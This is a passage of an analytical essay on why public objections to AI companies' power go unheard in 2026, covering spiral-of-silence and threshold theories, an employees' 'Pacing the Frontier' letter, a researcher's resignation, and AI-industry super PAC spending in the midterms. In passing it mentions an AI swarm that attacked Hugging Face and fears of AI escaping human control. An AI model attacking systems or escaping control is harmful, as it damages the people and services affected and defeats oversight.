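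Coverage could still be responsible for some of this. Industry sources aren't always reassuring. An AI executive who predicts that his products will wipe out half of all entry-level office jobs may frighten more people than any critic could. *The guarded engagement loop* also cites research showing that people respond more strongly to bad news than to good. Someone who reads nine dull articles about new products and one about a chatbot that encouraged a suicide will probably remember the one about the chatbot, so the average tone of the ten would be a poor guide to their effect on her. The most detailed counts of sources stop before the events of 2026, and coverage may have become more critical since.

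People also distrust AI companies for reasons unrelated to AI news. Many already distrusted business in general. Others have dealt with a customer service bot that couldn't help them, or have a child who can't find a first job. Direct experience gives people something to judge the news against, whether it raises or lowers their trust.

Party loyalty also affects opinion, but its effect is hard to separate from that of coverage. Democrats are far more likely than Republicans to see a high risk that AI will increase inequality. They may think so because they are Democrats, or because they watch channels that talk about inequality. When Broockman and Kalla paid Republicans to switch channels, some views that had looked like settled party loyalty changed within a month. Researchers can't tell from a survey of people's parties and favourite channels which one shaped their opinions of AI companies,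 because people choose their own channels.

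## Why the objections of a vocal minority may go unheard

Few people publicly object to the power of AI companies, either because few hold that opinion or because many hold it but most of them keep quiet. Politicians often ignore small groups that speak only for themselves, but if most of the public agrees with the objectors, ignoring them means ignoring a majority.

Polls suggest that many people share the vocal minority's objections but rarely raise them. When pollsters ask, large majorities agree that AI companies want more power and that Big Tech has too much, but few people brought up the subject when Slingshot Strategies let them talk freely about AI. These results cover only the milder complaint, because pollsters don't seem to have asked about the lasting takeover by a small group that Hadshar worries about. The people who expect such a takeover may actually be a minority, rather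 than part of a majority that rarely speaks up.

### Fear of isolation

In 1974 the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that fear of isolation leads people to hide opinions they believe are unpopular. They look to the media and the people around them to judge which opinions are gaining support. People who think their opinion is losing support talk about it less. Others then hear it less often and assume it has even fewer supporters, so more of those supporters go quiet. Noelle-Neumann called this a spiral of silence. Eventually only a few committed people may still speak up, and they seem eccentric even if half the country privately agrees with them.

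Montgomery College's textbook chapter *Spiral of Silence* traces the spiral to great public uncertainty about a topic combined with growing communication about it. AI in 2026 fits that description well.

Even so, the average effect is small. *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (2018), a meta-analysis by Jörg Matthes and colleagues, combines 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants. The correlation between how much support people think their opinion has and whether they express it was 0.10, so perceived support accounts for about 1% of the variation in speaking up. The link was no weaker online than offline. The correlation was higher, at 0.34, when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about "obtrusive" issues, meaning ones they experience directly. In those conversations, perceived support accounts for about 12% of the variation.

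These correlations don't show which came first, since people who talk a lot may assume that others agree with them. Matthes's *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence* came closer to testing the spiral by surveying the same people three times about unemployment. It found that as their sense of prevailing opinion changed, their willingness to speak changed too.

Most people don't directly experience an AI company's influence over government, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide, and fear of isolation can't explain much of the silence. That fear may matter more in a town where a data centre is going up and half the neighbours hope to work there. The polls are also evidence against the theory, because someone who says AI companies want power will usually find the other person agrees. She has little reason to fear isolation unless she has badly misjudged what other people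 think.

### Guessing what others think

People misjudge one another's views on other subjects. When most members of a group are wrong about what the rest believe, psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality*, asked 6,119 Americans about climate policies. Between 66% and 80% supported the major ones, but respondents guessed, on average, that only 37% to 43% of Americans did. Law and Syropoulos (2025), in *Actual and Perceived Concern for Future Generations*, report that Americans also underestimate how much others care about future generations.

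Comparable figures for AI don't seem to exist. People may underestimate distrust of AI companies in the same way, but they could just as well overestimate it. The news in 2026 was full of fights over data centres, and someone following them might think that nearly everyone hates the industry. A pollster could settle this by asking people whether AI companies have too much power, and then what percentage of Americans they think would say yes. If the average guess was 40% and the true figure was 71%, the share that the Little Tech Association's poll found for Big Tech, many people would be keeping quiet about an opinion that most Americans share.

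Correcting the error still might not get them talking, because people also keep quiet about things that don't interest them much. Most of the evidence on salience supports that simpler explanation.

Employees of AI companies have better reasons for silence, because they could lose their jobs for speaking out. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 13 current and former employees, six of them anonymous, asked AI companies to let staff criticise the companies over risks. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated. They also wrote that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation" (quoted in The Hill).

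Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees later signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", that describes something close to a textbook case of pluralistic ignorance. They believed the US government was pressing each company to drop its limits on military uses of AI by making it fear that the others would give in. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their reply: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." They published their names to counter it.

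### One person in a hundred

Even when people know what others think, they may wait for others to act. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group she would have to see join before she did. An instigator has a threshold of zero and will riot alone. A respectable citizen with a lot to lose might wait until 80% or 90% of the group had joined.

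Granovetter's best-known example is a crowd of 100 people in which one person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. The person who was waiting for one rioter then joins. That makes two, which is enough for the next person, and the riot grows until all 100 have joined.

If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the instigator would still break a window, but nobody would be willing to follow just one person, so the riot would stop there. The average threshold would be only 0.01 higher. Granovetter remarked that a newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

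In general, let N(k) be the number of people whose threshold is k or less. If k people are taking part now, N(k) will take part next, and the process stops when

N(k) = k.

In the first crowd N(1) is 2, so it continues. In the second N(1) is 1, so it doesn't.

The model works as well for signing a petition or criticising an employer as it does for riots. It means the number of people who speak up is a poor measure of how many would like to. The news media also matter, because people outside the crowd can't count the protesters themselves. If ten employees object to something their company has done and no newspaper reports it, a colleague elsewhere with a threshold of ten still thinks nobody has objected.

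In *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, Slee (2012) criticizes the use of this kind of model to explain the Arab Spring uprisings, noting that very small differences in thresholds can produce very different results. This sensitivity is a weakness because nobody can measure thresholds accurately beforehand, so a researcher can find a set that fits any uprising once it has happened. The model is more useful as a warning against treating a small protest as proof that the public is content.

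### Who finds it worth organising

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Suppose a law would cost each of five AI companies $200 million a year and would be worth $10 a year to each of 260 million American adults. The public would gain $2.6 billion a year and the companies would lose $1 billion. But any one of the companies would come out ahead by paying for a $20 million campaign against the law by itself. No citizen would spend more than $10 supporting the law, and each would get the same benefit by leaving the work to others, so nobody will campaign for it if everyone reasons that way.

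Olson thought that large groups overcame this mainly by offering benefits only to members, or by forcing people to join, as some unions did. His theory explains why AI firms can fund super PACs more easily than their critics can, but it is too pessimistic about everyone else. Millions of people have joined environmental groups and marched against wars for no personal gain. Rich donors and foundations can also pay for campaigns that the beneficiaries wouldn't fund themselves.

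Objectors can also benefit from the advantage Olson attributes to small groups. The people who live beside a planned data centre are few, stand to lose a lot, and can all attend the same county meeting, which may partly explain why local campaigns against data centres have done so well. The few thousand researchers at the leading AI companies are also a small group and already know each other. The loss of political influence to AI companies is harder to organise against because it is spread thinly over the whole population.

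### How reporters cover protests

People without money or official positions can still protest in the street, but they depend on how reporters describe them. In the 1980s Joseph Chan and Chin-Chuan Lee, who studied Hong Kong's newspapers, named a set of habits in such reports the "protest paradigm". Reporters who follow it describe the arrests, blocked traffic and strange costumes, rely on the police's account of events, and say little about what the protesters want. Douglas McLeod tested the effect in a 1995 experiment with two television reports on the same anarchist protest in Minneapolis. Viewers of the report that treated the protesters more harshly were more critical of them and less critical of the police.

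Reporters don't treat all protests alike. In a 2019 study, Danielle Kilgo and Summer Harlow compared how Texas newspapers covered protests for many causes. They found that protests about racism against Black people and about Indigenous rights got the worst coverage. Nobody appears to have measured how coverage of AI protests compares.

Protest tactics that attract more news coverage can also distract from the protesters' objections. PauseAI, a group that began in the Netherlands in 2023, mostly holds peaceful demonstrations, which editors can easily ignore. Members of Stop AI, a Californian group that wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. That is more newsworthy, but reporters can easily write about the blockade instead of superintelligence.

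### Obstacles particular to AI

Much of what AI's critics say is technical, a problem that opponents of a war or a pipeline don't have. "Recursive self-improvement" means that AI systems help to build better AI systems, and "alignment" means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intended. A reporter has to explain each term before getting to the objection. "Concentration of power" uses ordinary words but is just as abstract.

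Many of the best-known warnings also come from people who profit from AI. An executive who says his product could end civilisation is also implying that it is extremely powerful, which may appeal to investors. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on AI's dangers in January 2026, Quartz called it partly "a positioning statement". Suspicion of self-interest is hard to dispel, because readers can't tell from such an essay whether the executive is sincere.

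Earlier alarms make new ones harder to believe. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The companies carried on and no catastrophe followed. Amodei himself now writes that a pause "made little sense back then", since the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

A warning about a risk can be correct even if the harm never happens. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. If the true figure is 10%, nine times out of ten he will look like an alarmist despite having judged the odds correctly. People who warn about concentrated power may have an even harder time, because a gradual shift has no single date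 when they could say they were right.

Objectors also disagree with each other. Amazon employees who wrote AECJ's *AI Open Letter* objected to the company's AI plans because of rising authoritarianism, the climate and their own jobs. Others worry mainly about future systems escaping human control, a concern that some critics of present harms consider a distraction. This split may be narrower than it looks. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, one speaker on the pessimistic side complained that speculation hides present harms, while six blamed complacency and denial. Hoes and Gilardi also found little evidence in their experiments that headlines about extinction make people care less about present harms.

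Even people who fear the same thing quarrel with each other. In his January essay, Amodei criticised what he called "doomerism" and blamed sensational voices for a backlash against concern about AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei was caricaturing people more worried than himself in order to look moderate. A politician who wants a reason to do nothing may take this as a sign that the field can't agree on what it is asking for.

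### The employees' letter

Despite these obstacles, some objections reached a very wide audience in 2026. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI could soon accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development.

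Mowshowitz reprinted the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and put the number of signers at 1,224. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Mowshowitz quotes one count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, or about 4% across the three companies.

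So the signers were a small minority among their colleagues, and the count doesn't show whether the other 96% disagreed, never saw the statement or preferred not to sign. Some signers were evidently cautious. akrolsmir, a user of the software site GitHub, saved a copy of the list on the first day, and 267 of its 1,134 entries (nearly a quarter) were anonymous, even though two of the largest employers had publicly endorsed the statement. Amodei's signature may have made his employees feel safer about signing, as a threshold model would predict, but they may also have signed because Anthropic attracts people who already worry about AI.

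The signers faced a different problem from the one "We Will Not Be Divided" was meant to solve. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma. For example, two companies might each earn 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race, but if only one slows down, it earns 1 and its rival earns 4. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and earn 2 instead of 3. People in Granovetter's crowd act once they see enough others acting, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma has a reason to speed up when it sees its rival slow down. That is why the employees asked for tools that governments could use to check and enforce an agreement, instead of asking their companies to announce one.

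Journalists had trouble conveying such a conditional request. A CNN report carried by 6abc, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), first said that the staff had urged the government to slow the pace of AI, and only then described the tools they had asked for. Nolan (2026) got it right in the first sentence of *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, writing that the tools were for slowing down AI "if it ever becomes necessary". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stated that the text didn't call for a stop or a pause. The mistake let opponents attack a demand that the signers hadn't made.

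The statement's careful wording attracted signers but disappointed people who wanted something stronger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, called the statement "decent by the standards of 2024" but thought it played down the danger.

### The resignation

Jacob Coxon was one of the signers. On 8 September the 27-year-old researcher resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. One person can account for several views, but few statements by an AI researcher can have spread as widely.

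Coxon anticipated the charge that he was advertising the technology. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* quotes him as saying, "This is not a marketing stunt." His denial was more credible than most because he had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and employees' shares vested only after six. Hubinger then wrote publicly that Coxon was right, adding that current models couldn't cause extinction but that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026) also reported this point in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

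Coxon also told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried about what it might do under more pressure. His complaint is therefore milder than "gambling with our lives" suggests, and closer to the argument in the employees' letter. He wanted the companies to coordinate and suggested a temporary ban on improving AI models.

He objected partly to who makes the decision. He wrote that entering a race to build self-improving AI was a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", its internal chat system. He told WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic saw the next year or two as the time when it and its competitors would "decide the fate of humanity". That is a complaint about concentrated power, but IBTimes Australia observes that the line about extinction was "the one that traveled". Of the articles cited here, only *'It Could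 Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* (Kanchwala, 2026) mentions in its summary his view that safety decisions shouldn't stay inside companies.

### The chief executive's essay

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his own essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI was advancing faster because it was helping to build its successors, and that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that their governments then try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators this access.

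The order of events looks like one of Granovetter's cascades. Over a thousand employees signed a letter, one of them resigned, a senior colleague backed him, and then the chief executive called for a slowdown and his rivals agreed. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Coxon's post helped make such concerns mainstream. But Amodei had already signed the letter in July, and the attack on Hugging Face could have prompted each of them to act independently. In a cascade, people act because others have acted, and the dates alone can't show whether that happened here.

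Amodei got attention but not the benefit of the doubt. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported his proposal, and more than two thirds of Americans had followed the news about the companies' calls for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all help Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf also doubts that the evaluators could stay independent. He argues that evaluators who earned a fraction of what the engineers beside them did would end up applying for jobs at Anthropic, while evaluators who earned as much would probably be paid by somebody close to the company. He compares this with the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron before Enron collapsed, and says that bank supervisors can do their work only because the government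 requires it.

### Protest in the street

Hassabis had heard a similar idea a year earlier from someone with much less influence. In September 2025, Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. He wanted Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop releasing its most advanced models if the other leading companies did the same. Guido Reichstadter was then on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, and wanted the company to stop altogether.

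Trazzi's request, like the plan from Amodei that Hassabis welcomed in 2026, was conditional on what other companies did. The Hugging Face attack happened between the two and gave Hassabis new reasons to worry, and supporting a general plan commits him to less than Trazzi wanted. Still, the strikers got far less attention than Amodei did, probably partly because he is a chief executive.

Protests about AI remained small in 2026. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press report on the AP's October poll, has a photograph of people with signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. The printed caption gives the poll's main finding but doesn't mention the people. Only the alt text, a description for people who can't see the image, identifies them as "a small group of people supporting restrictions on artificial intelligence".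 It doesn't fit the protest paradigm because it states what they want, but most readers never see it. In the poll, 64% of adults shared the group's worry that AI was moving too fast, but a reader who saw only the photograph might have guessed a much lower figure.

Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, may be more typical of that 64% than the people with signs. He told the AP that he expected self-driving trucks to take his job and, with reasoning similar to what Olson described, added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it, you know."

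### Where power came into it

| Objection | Who spoke | What they wanted | What coverage stressed | Concentrated power in the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Over 1,200 employees, including executives | Tools for slowing AI development if necessary | A slowdown, sometimes as if the signers wanted it at once | Absent from the text |
| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | One researcher | Coordination, perhaps a temporary ban on improving models | Extinction | Present, but little noticed |
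| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | A chief executive | Outside evaluators, then agreements between companies and between countries | The slowdown and his motives | Missing from the main risks he lists |
| Street protest, 2025–2026 | Small groups of campaigners | A pause or a ban | Nobody has counted | Part of PauseAI's demand for democratic control |

The most widely heard objections in 2026 came from insiders and were mainly about losing control of AI. The employees could hardly have added a sentence about the power of AI companies to their statement without losing signatures, because executives would have been signing a complaint about themselves. Some employees raised the matter individually. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, for example, wrote that democratic processes, not individual laboratories, should determine the pace of progress.

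In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei named the balance of power between state and society as an area for policy. The main risks he lists at the start of the September essay are loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. He doesn't list an American company having too much power, though he does warn there about AI in the hands of "authoritarian powers" and says that society must have a say in how people use the technology.

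Amodei's critics raised the danger of concentrated power instead. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that his rules would burden new companies and protect Anthropic from competition. China's Global Times, in a passage Alberto quotes, accused Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly. Karpf wants the government to make the decision instead of the companies, whereas The American Conservative warns that regulation would help the largest companies, so the two would disagree about almost any law. But both used this danger as an argument against Amodei's plan. Someone who first heard of it in the autumn of 2026 could easily have taken it as a reason to ignore the people asking for caution.

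## How opinion reached politics, and what money did

Amodei wants governments to help set the pace of AI, and Americans elected a new Congress in November 2026. Public opinion restrains a powerful company only if politicians expect to lose something by ignoring the public. Voters have to know where a candidate stands on AI and care enough to change their vote over it, and the race has to be close enough for their votes to matter. Political scientists disagree about how often this happens on any issue.

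### Whose preferences predict policy

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page concluded that average Americans have "little or no independent influence" on what their government does. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured a proposed policy change. For each question, they estimated support among people at the median income and among those at the 90th percentile, whom they treated as the economic elite. They also recorded which way interest groups leaned and whether the change happened within four years.

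The preferences of average citizens, the elite and interest groups each predicted policy when Gilens and Page looked at them separately. They then put all three into one regression, which estimates how much each matters when the others are held constant. The coefficient for average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while the elite's fell only from 0.81 to 0.76 and the interest groups' from 0.59 to 0.56. Average citizens still got much of what they wanted, but according to Gilens and Page this was only because richer people wanted it too.

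The main statistical criticism is that the two income groups agree so often that a regression can hardly separate their influence. The correlation between their preferences was 0.78, even after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. Bashir (2015) simulated data with the same correlation and a known level of influence for average citizens. When he set that influence at about 0.4, more than half the elite's, the method still estimated it as near zero in over 20% of trials. With a weaker correlation, the problem went away. By his estimate, a true coefficient of 0.41 was about 40% as likely to produce the published result as a true coefficient of 0.03. The result therefore favours low influence, but not strongly enough to rule out substantial influence.

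Simple counts of which policies were adopted suggest less dominance by the rich. Bashir found that policies supported by at least 80% of middle-income people were adopted about 47% of the time, compared with 52% for policies with the same level of support among the elite. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien counted how often each group got its way. According to the Institute for Free Speech, which opposes limits on campaign money, they found that the rich and the middle agreed about 90% of the time and that the rich won 53% of the disagreements. If the groups disagreed on a tenth of the 1,779 questions, the margin of error on that 53% is about seven points, so they may have won equally often.

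In another criticism, Peter Enns argues in a new article that Gilens created a false impression in his earlier research on income groups by looking only at policies on which the groups differed. A reader's comment under Gelman (2026), *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires ...”?*, gives an example of how this could happen. Suppose 30% of the poor and 70% of the rich support one policy, the figures are reversed for another, and the government weighs both groups equally. Both then have the same chance of passing, even though each group's support differs by 40 points between the two policies, so neither group seems to have any influence.

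Gelman accepts the statistical point but still thinks rich people have far more influence. Enns replies that these data can't settle it, because someone at the 90th percentile is nothing like a billionaire. The surveys also cover only proposals that were already on the agenda. If the richest people can prevent a proposal from being made, such as a limit on how much computing capacity one company may own, pollsters won't ask about it and no count of wins and losses will include it.

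Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Xu (2025) found that after the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision loosened the limits on political spending, the share of electoral giving from the top 1% of donors rose 2.7-fold. Legislators' votes also moved towards the preferences of the wealthy, most of all on bills that divided rich and poor. Other things changed in American politics after 2010, so the decision may not have caused all of this.

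### Loyalty to a party

People may still vote for a politician whose conduct they object to. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) tested how many Americans would stop supporting a candidate over undemocratic conduct. In 2018 they asked 1,691 people to each make 16 choices between two invented candidates for a state legislature. They randomly varied the candidates' party, policies, age, race and profession. Some candidates also took an undemocratic position, such as wanting fewer polling stations in areas that supported the other party, or saying that the governor should ignore rulings by judges the other party had appointed.

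An undemocratic position cut a candidate's share of the vote by 11.7 points, from 50% to 38.3%. The loss was only 3.5 points when the candidates had the combinations of party and policy that real elections usually offer. Just 13.1% of respondents would abandon their own party's candidate over an undemocratic position when the alternative was the other party's candidate. Respondents knew what they were tolerating, because the vast majority had correctly rated such practices as undemocratic a few weeks before. They punished extramarital affairs and unpaid taxes more severely than undemocratic positions.

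Graham and Svolik also studied a real case, the 2017 election for Montana's seat in the House of Representatives. On the eve of the election, one of the two main candidates assaulted a journalist. Many people had already voted by post, so the researchers could compare their votes with those cast the next day. The candidate lost support in politically moderate precincts but not in strongly partisan ones.

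Losing 3.5 points would defeat a candidate heading for 52% of the vote but not one heading for 60%. Being seen as too close to AI companies would probably also matter mainly in close races, although AI divides the parties less than most issues do. Party loyalty also matters much less in a primary, where every candidate belongs to the same party, and in a local vote on a data centre, so people can vote against the industry in either without helping the party they dislike.

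### The two networks

Most of the AI industry's organised election money in 2026 went through two networks of super PACs. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on a federal race if it doesn't coordinate with the candidate.

The Leading the Future network launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The network copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to punish opponents and reward friends in both parties.

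Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, both former members of Congress, founded Public First to support candidates who want stricter rules. Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave much more to an associated nonprofit but barred it from spending the money on elections, as Sledge notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). That condition may make little practical difference if Anthropic's gift frees other donors' money for campaigns. Millions more came from donors whose names are not public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

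People who saw the advertisements often could not tell that they concerned AI. One promoted Representative Celeste Maloy to Utah Republicans as someone Trump admired, and another praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies. In Texas, an early advertisement from Leading the Future's Republican arm mentioned only "promoting American technology investment" (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). This is a sensible way to win a seat, but it gave voters little indication that AI policy was at stake, despite the tens of millions of dollars spent over it.

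Published totals for this spending differ widely.

| Amount | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $125 million | What Leading the Future says it raised in the second half of 2025 | HR NEWS |
| $50.3 million | What its main committee reported raising directly | HR NEWS |
| $50.7 million | Both networks' spending on primaries | Sledge |
| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
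| At least $54 million | Leading the Future's spending on the midterms | NDTV Profit |
| More than $63 million | Public First's spending on the midterms, by its own count | NDTV Profit |

The last two rows add up to $117 million, $38 million more than the $79 million in the row above them. Some counts include only money that a super PAC reported spending for or against a candidate for Congress. They leave out salaries, state races and "issue ads" by nonprofits such as Leading the Future's Build American AI, which doesn't have to disclose its donors (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). Counts of money raised are higher still, because groups keep some of it for later and one committee may pass money to another.

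Reported spending can vary even for a single race. Figures for what the industry spent on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, range from over $2 million to $4.8 million. The lowest covers only Leading the Future's Republican arm, while the highest includes Building the Future, a newer super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future's network.

Both networks spent far less than the largest spenders. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the election, and Fairshake spent $166 million. Some of the networks' donors also gave heavily elsewhere. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million over the cycle, mainly to Republicans, and the Brockmans $50 million. Any account of how AI wealth affected this election would have to include those gifts, though much of the money had nothing to do with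 AI policy.

### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member, co-wrote the RAISE Act, which makes developers of the most advanced models publish safety plans and report serious incidents. When he ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, Leading the Future made him its first major target. It began advertising against him in December 2025, six months before the Democratic primary.

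The network spent more than $8.1 million trying to defeat Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the combined total for this one House race slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries. Bores came second to Micah Lasher. Afterwards he blamed AI "oligarchs", according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

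The result is weaker evidence of the industry's power than it seems. The side that spent almost twice as much lost, so money alone can't explain it. Attack advertisements may work better than supportive ones, the $15 million may have made Bores look like one AI company's candidate, or he may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the district did not choose an opponent of regulation.

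Leading the Future's plan could work even if its advertisements didn't decide the race. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, told WIRED that the network wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers out of regulating AI at all. A state legislator who hears that the author of an AI law has lost after an $8 million campaign might drop her own bill, whether or not the advertisements caused the loss. Public First's $15 million sent the opposite message, that a candidate who angers the industry can expect help.

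Leading the Future also lost some of its support because of its campaign against Bores. OpenAI employees objected strongly, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democrat among the super PAC's named funders, said through a spokesperson in October that he wouldn't give again. That month Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. An AI company's employees can evidently restrain its executives in a way that voters can't, because the executives need the employees to stay.

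### Forty-one out of 48

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress and 41 (85%) won, while 10 (59%) of Public First's 17 candidates won. NDTV Profit published these figures, from a syndicated wire report, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. The success rates reflect each network's choice of candidates more than the effect of its money.

Leading the Future mostly backed candidates who were going to win anyway. Suppose a group supports 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 40% chance. On average, about 41 of the 48 will win even if the group's money changes no votes. Sledge compared spending records with independent ratings of each race and found that, by late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. A fair test would compare the number of winners with the number those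 ratings predicted.

In the primaries, by contrast, the networks had spent most of their money on races whose outcome was in doubt. In one of them, Al Olszewski, a Montana Republican, lost by 30 points after a super PAC that Brockman had helped to fund spent $877,000 on his opponent. The margin was so wide that he might well have lost even without the advertisements.

The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, citing WIRED, reports that Leading the Future lost most of its riskier bets in the general election. The most expensive of these was Graham, who lost to Democrat Annie Andrews in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Andrews had called her "Data Center Darline." Leading the Future also spent more than $500,000 each on Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, who both lost.

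Public First helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws. It also spent more than $1.6 million in the North Carolina primary supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat a progressive challenger, Nida Allam. Foushee leads a Democratic commission on AI and supports new rules, but Allam's supporters could fairly ask why money connected to an AI company was spent to protect an incumbent. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, spent over $1 million against Flint and as much against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman in California, and both lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

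Winning candidates don't always do what their backers hoped. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, now calls for federal "guardrails". But Leading the Future wants Congress to do little, and blocking a bill is much easier than passing one, so it needs only some of the politicians it backed to stay on its side.

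### AI or the national swing

Democrats won almost everywhere in November, including places they had rarely contested, so almost any position that Democrats held and Republicans didn't would look popular. Some winners, including Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas, had campaigned hard against data centres. Carson said Graham's defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you", and the founder of Guardrails Alliance called standing with the technology industry a catastrophe for Republicans, though both raise money on that message.

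Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology clients who has less reason to exaggerate, told Miller and colleagues that data centres had certainly been a factor and that the argument for beating China "did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to".

Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, suggests that the national swing mattered more than AI, because most Republicans supported by either network lost. If voters had been punishing candidates for siding with the industry, the Republicans whom Public First supported should have done noticeably better. But there were too few of them to be sure, and the advertisements rarely mentioned AI, so many voters may not have known which Republicans wanted stricter rules.

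CBS News found that most people who opposed a data centre in their community voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans, as Graham and Svolik's experiment would lead us to expect. People disliked what their party was doing but stayed with it, particularly when they were also thinking about the war with Iran, corruption and the cost of living.

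Even a few defecting voters could have decided a close race. To look for them, researchers could compare how far the vote moved between 2024 and 2026 in precincts near a proposed data centre and in similar precincts without one. Martin and McCrain used the same method to study Sinclair's stations.

### Why data centres

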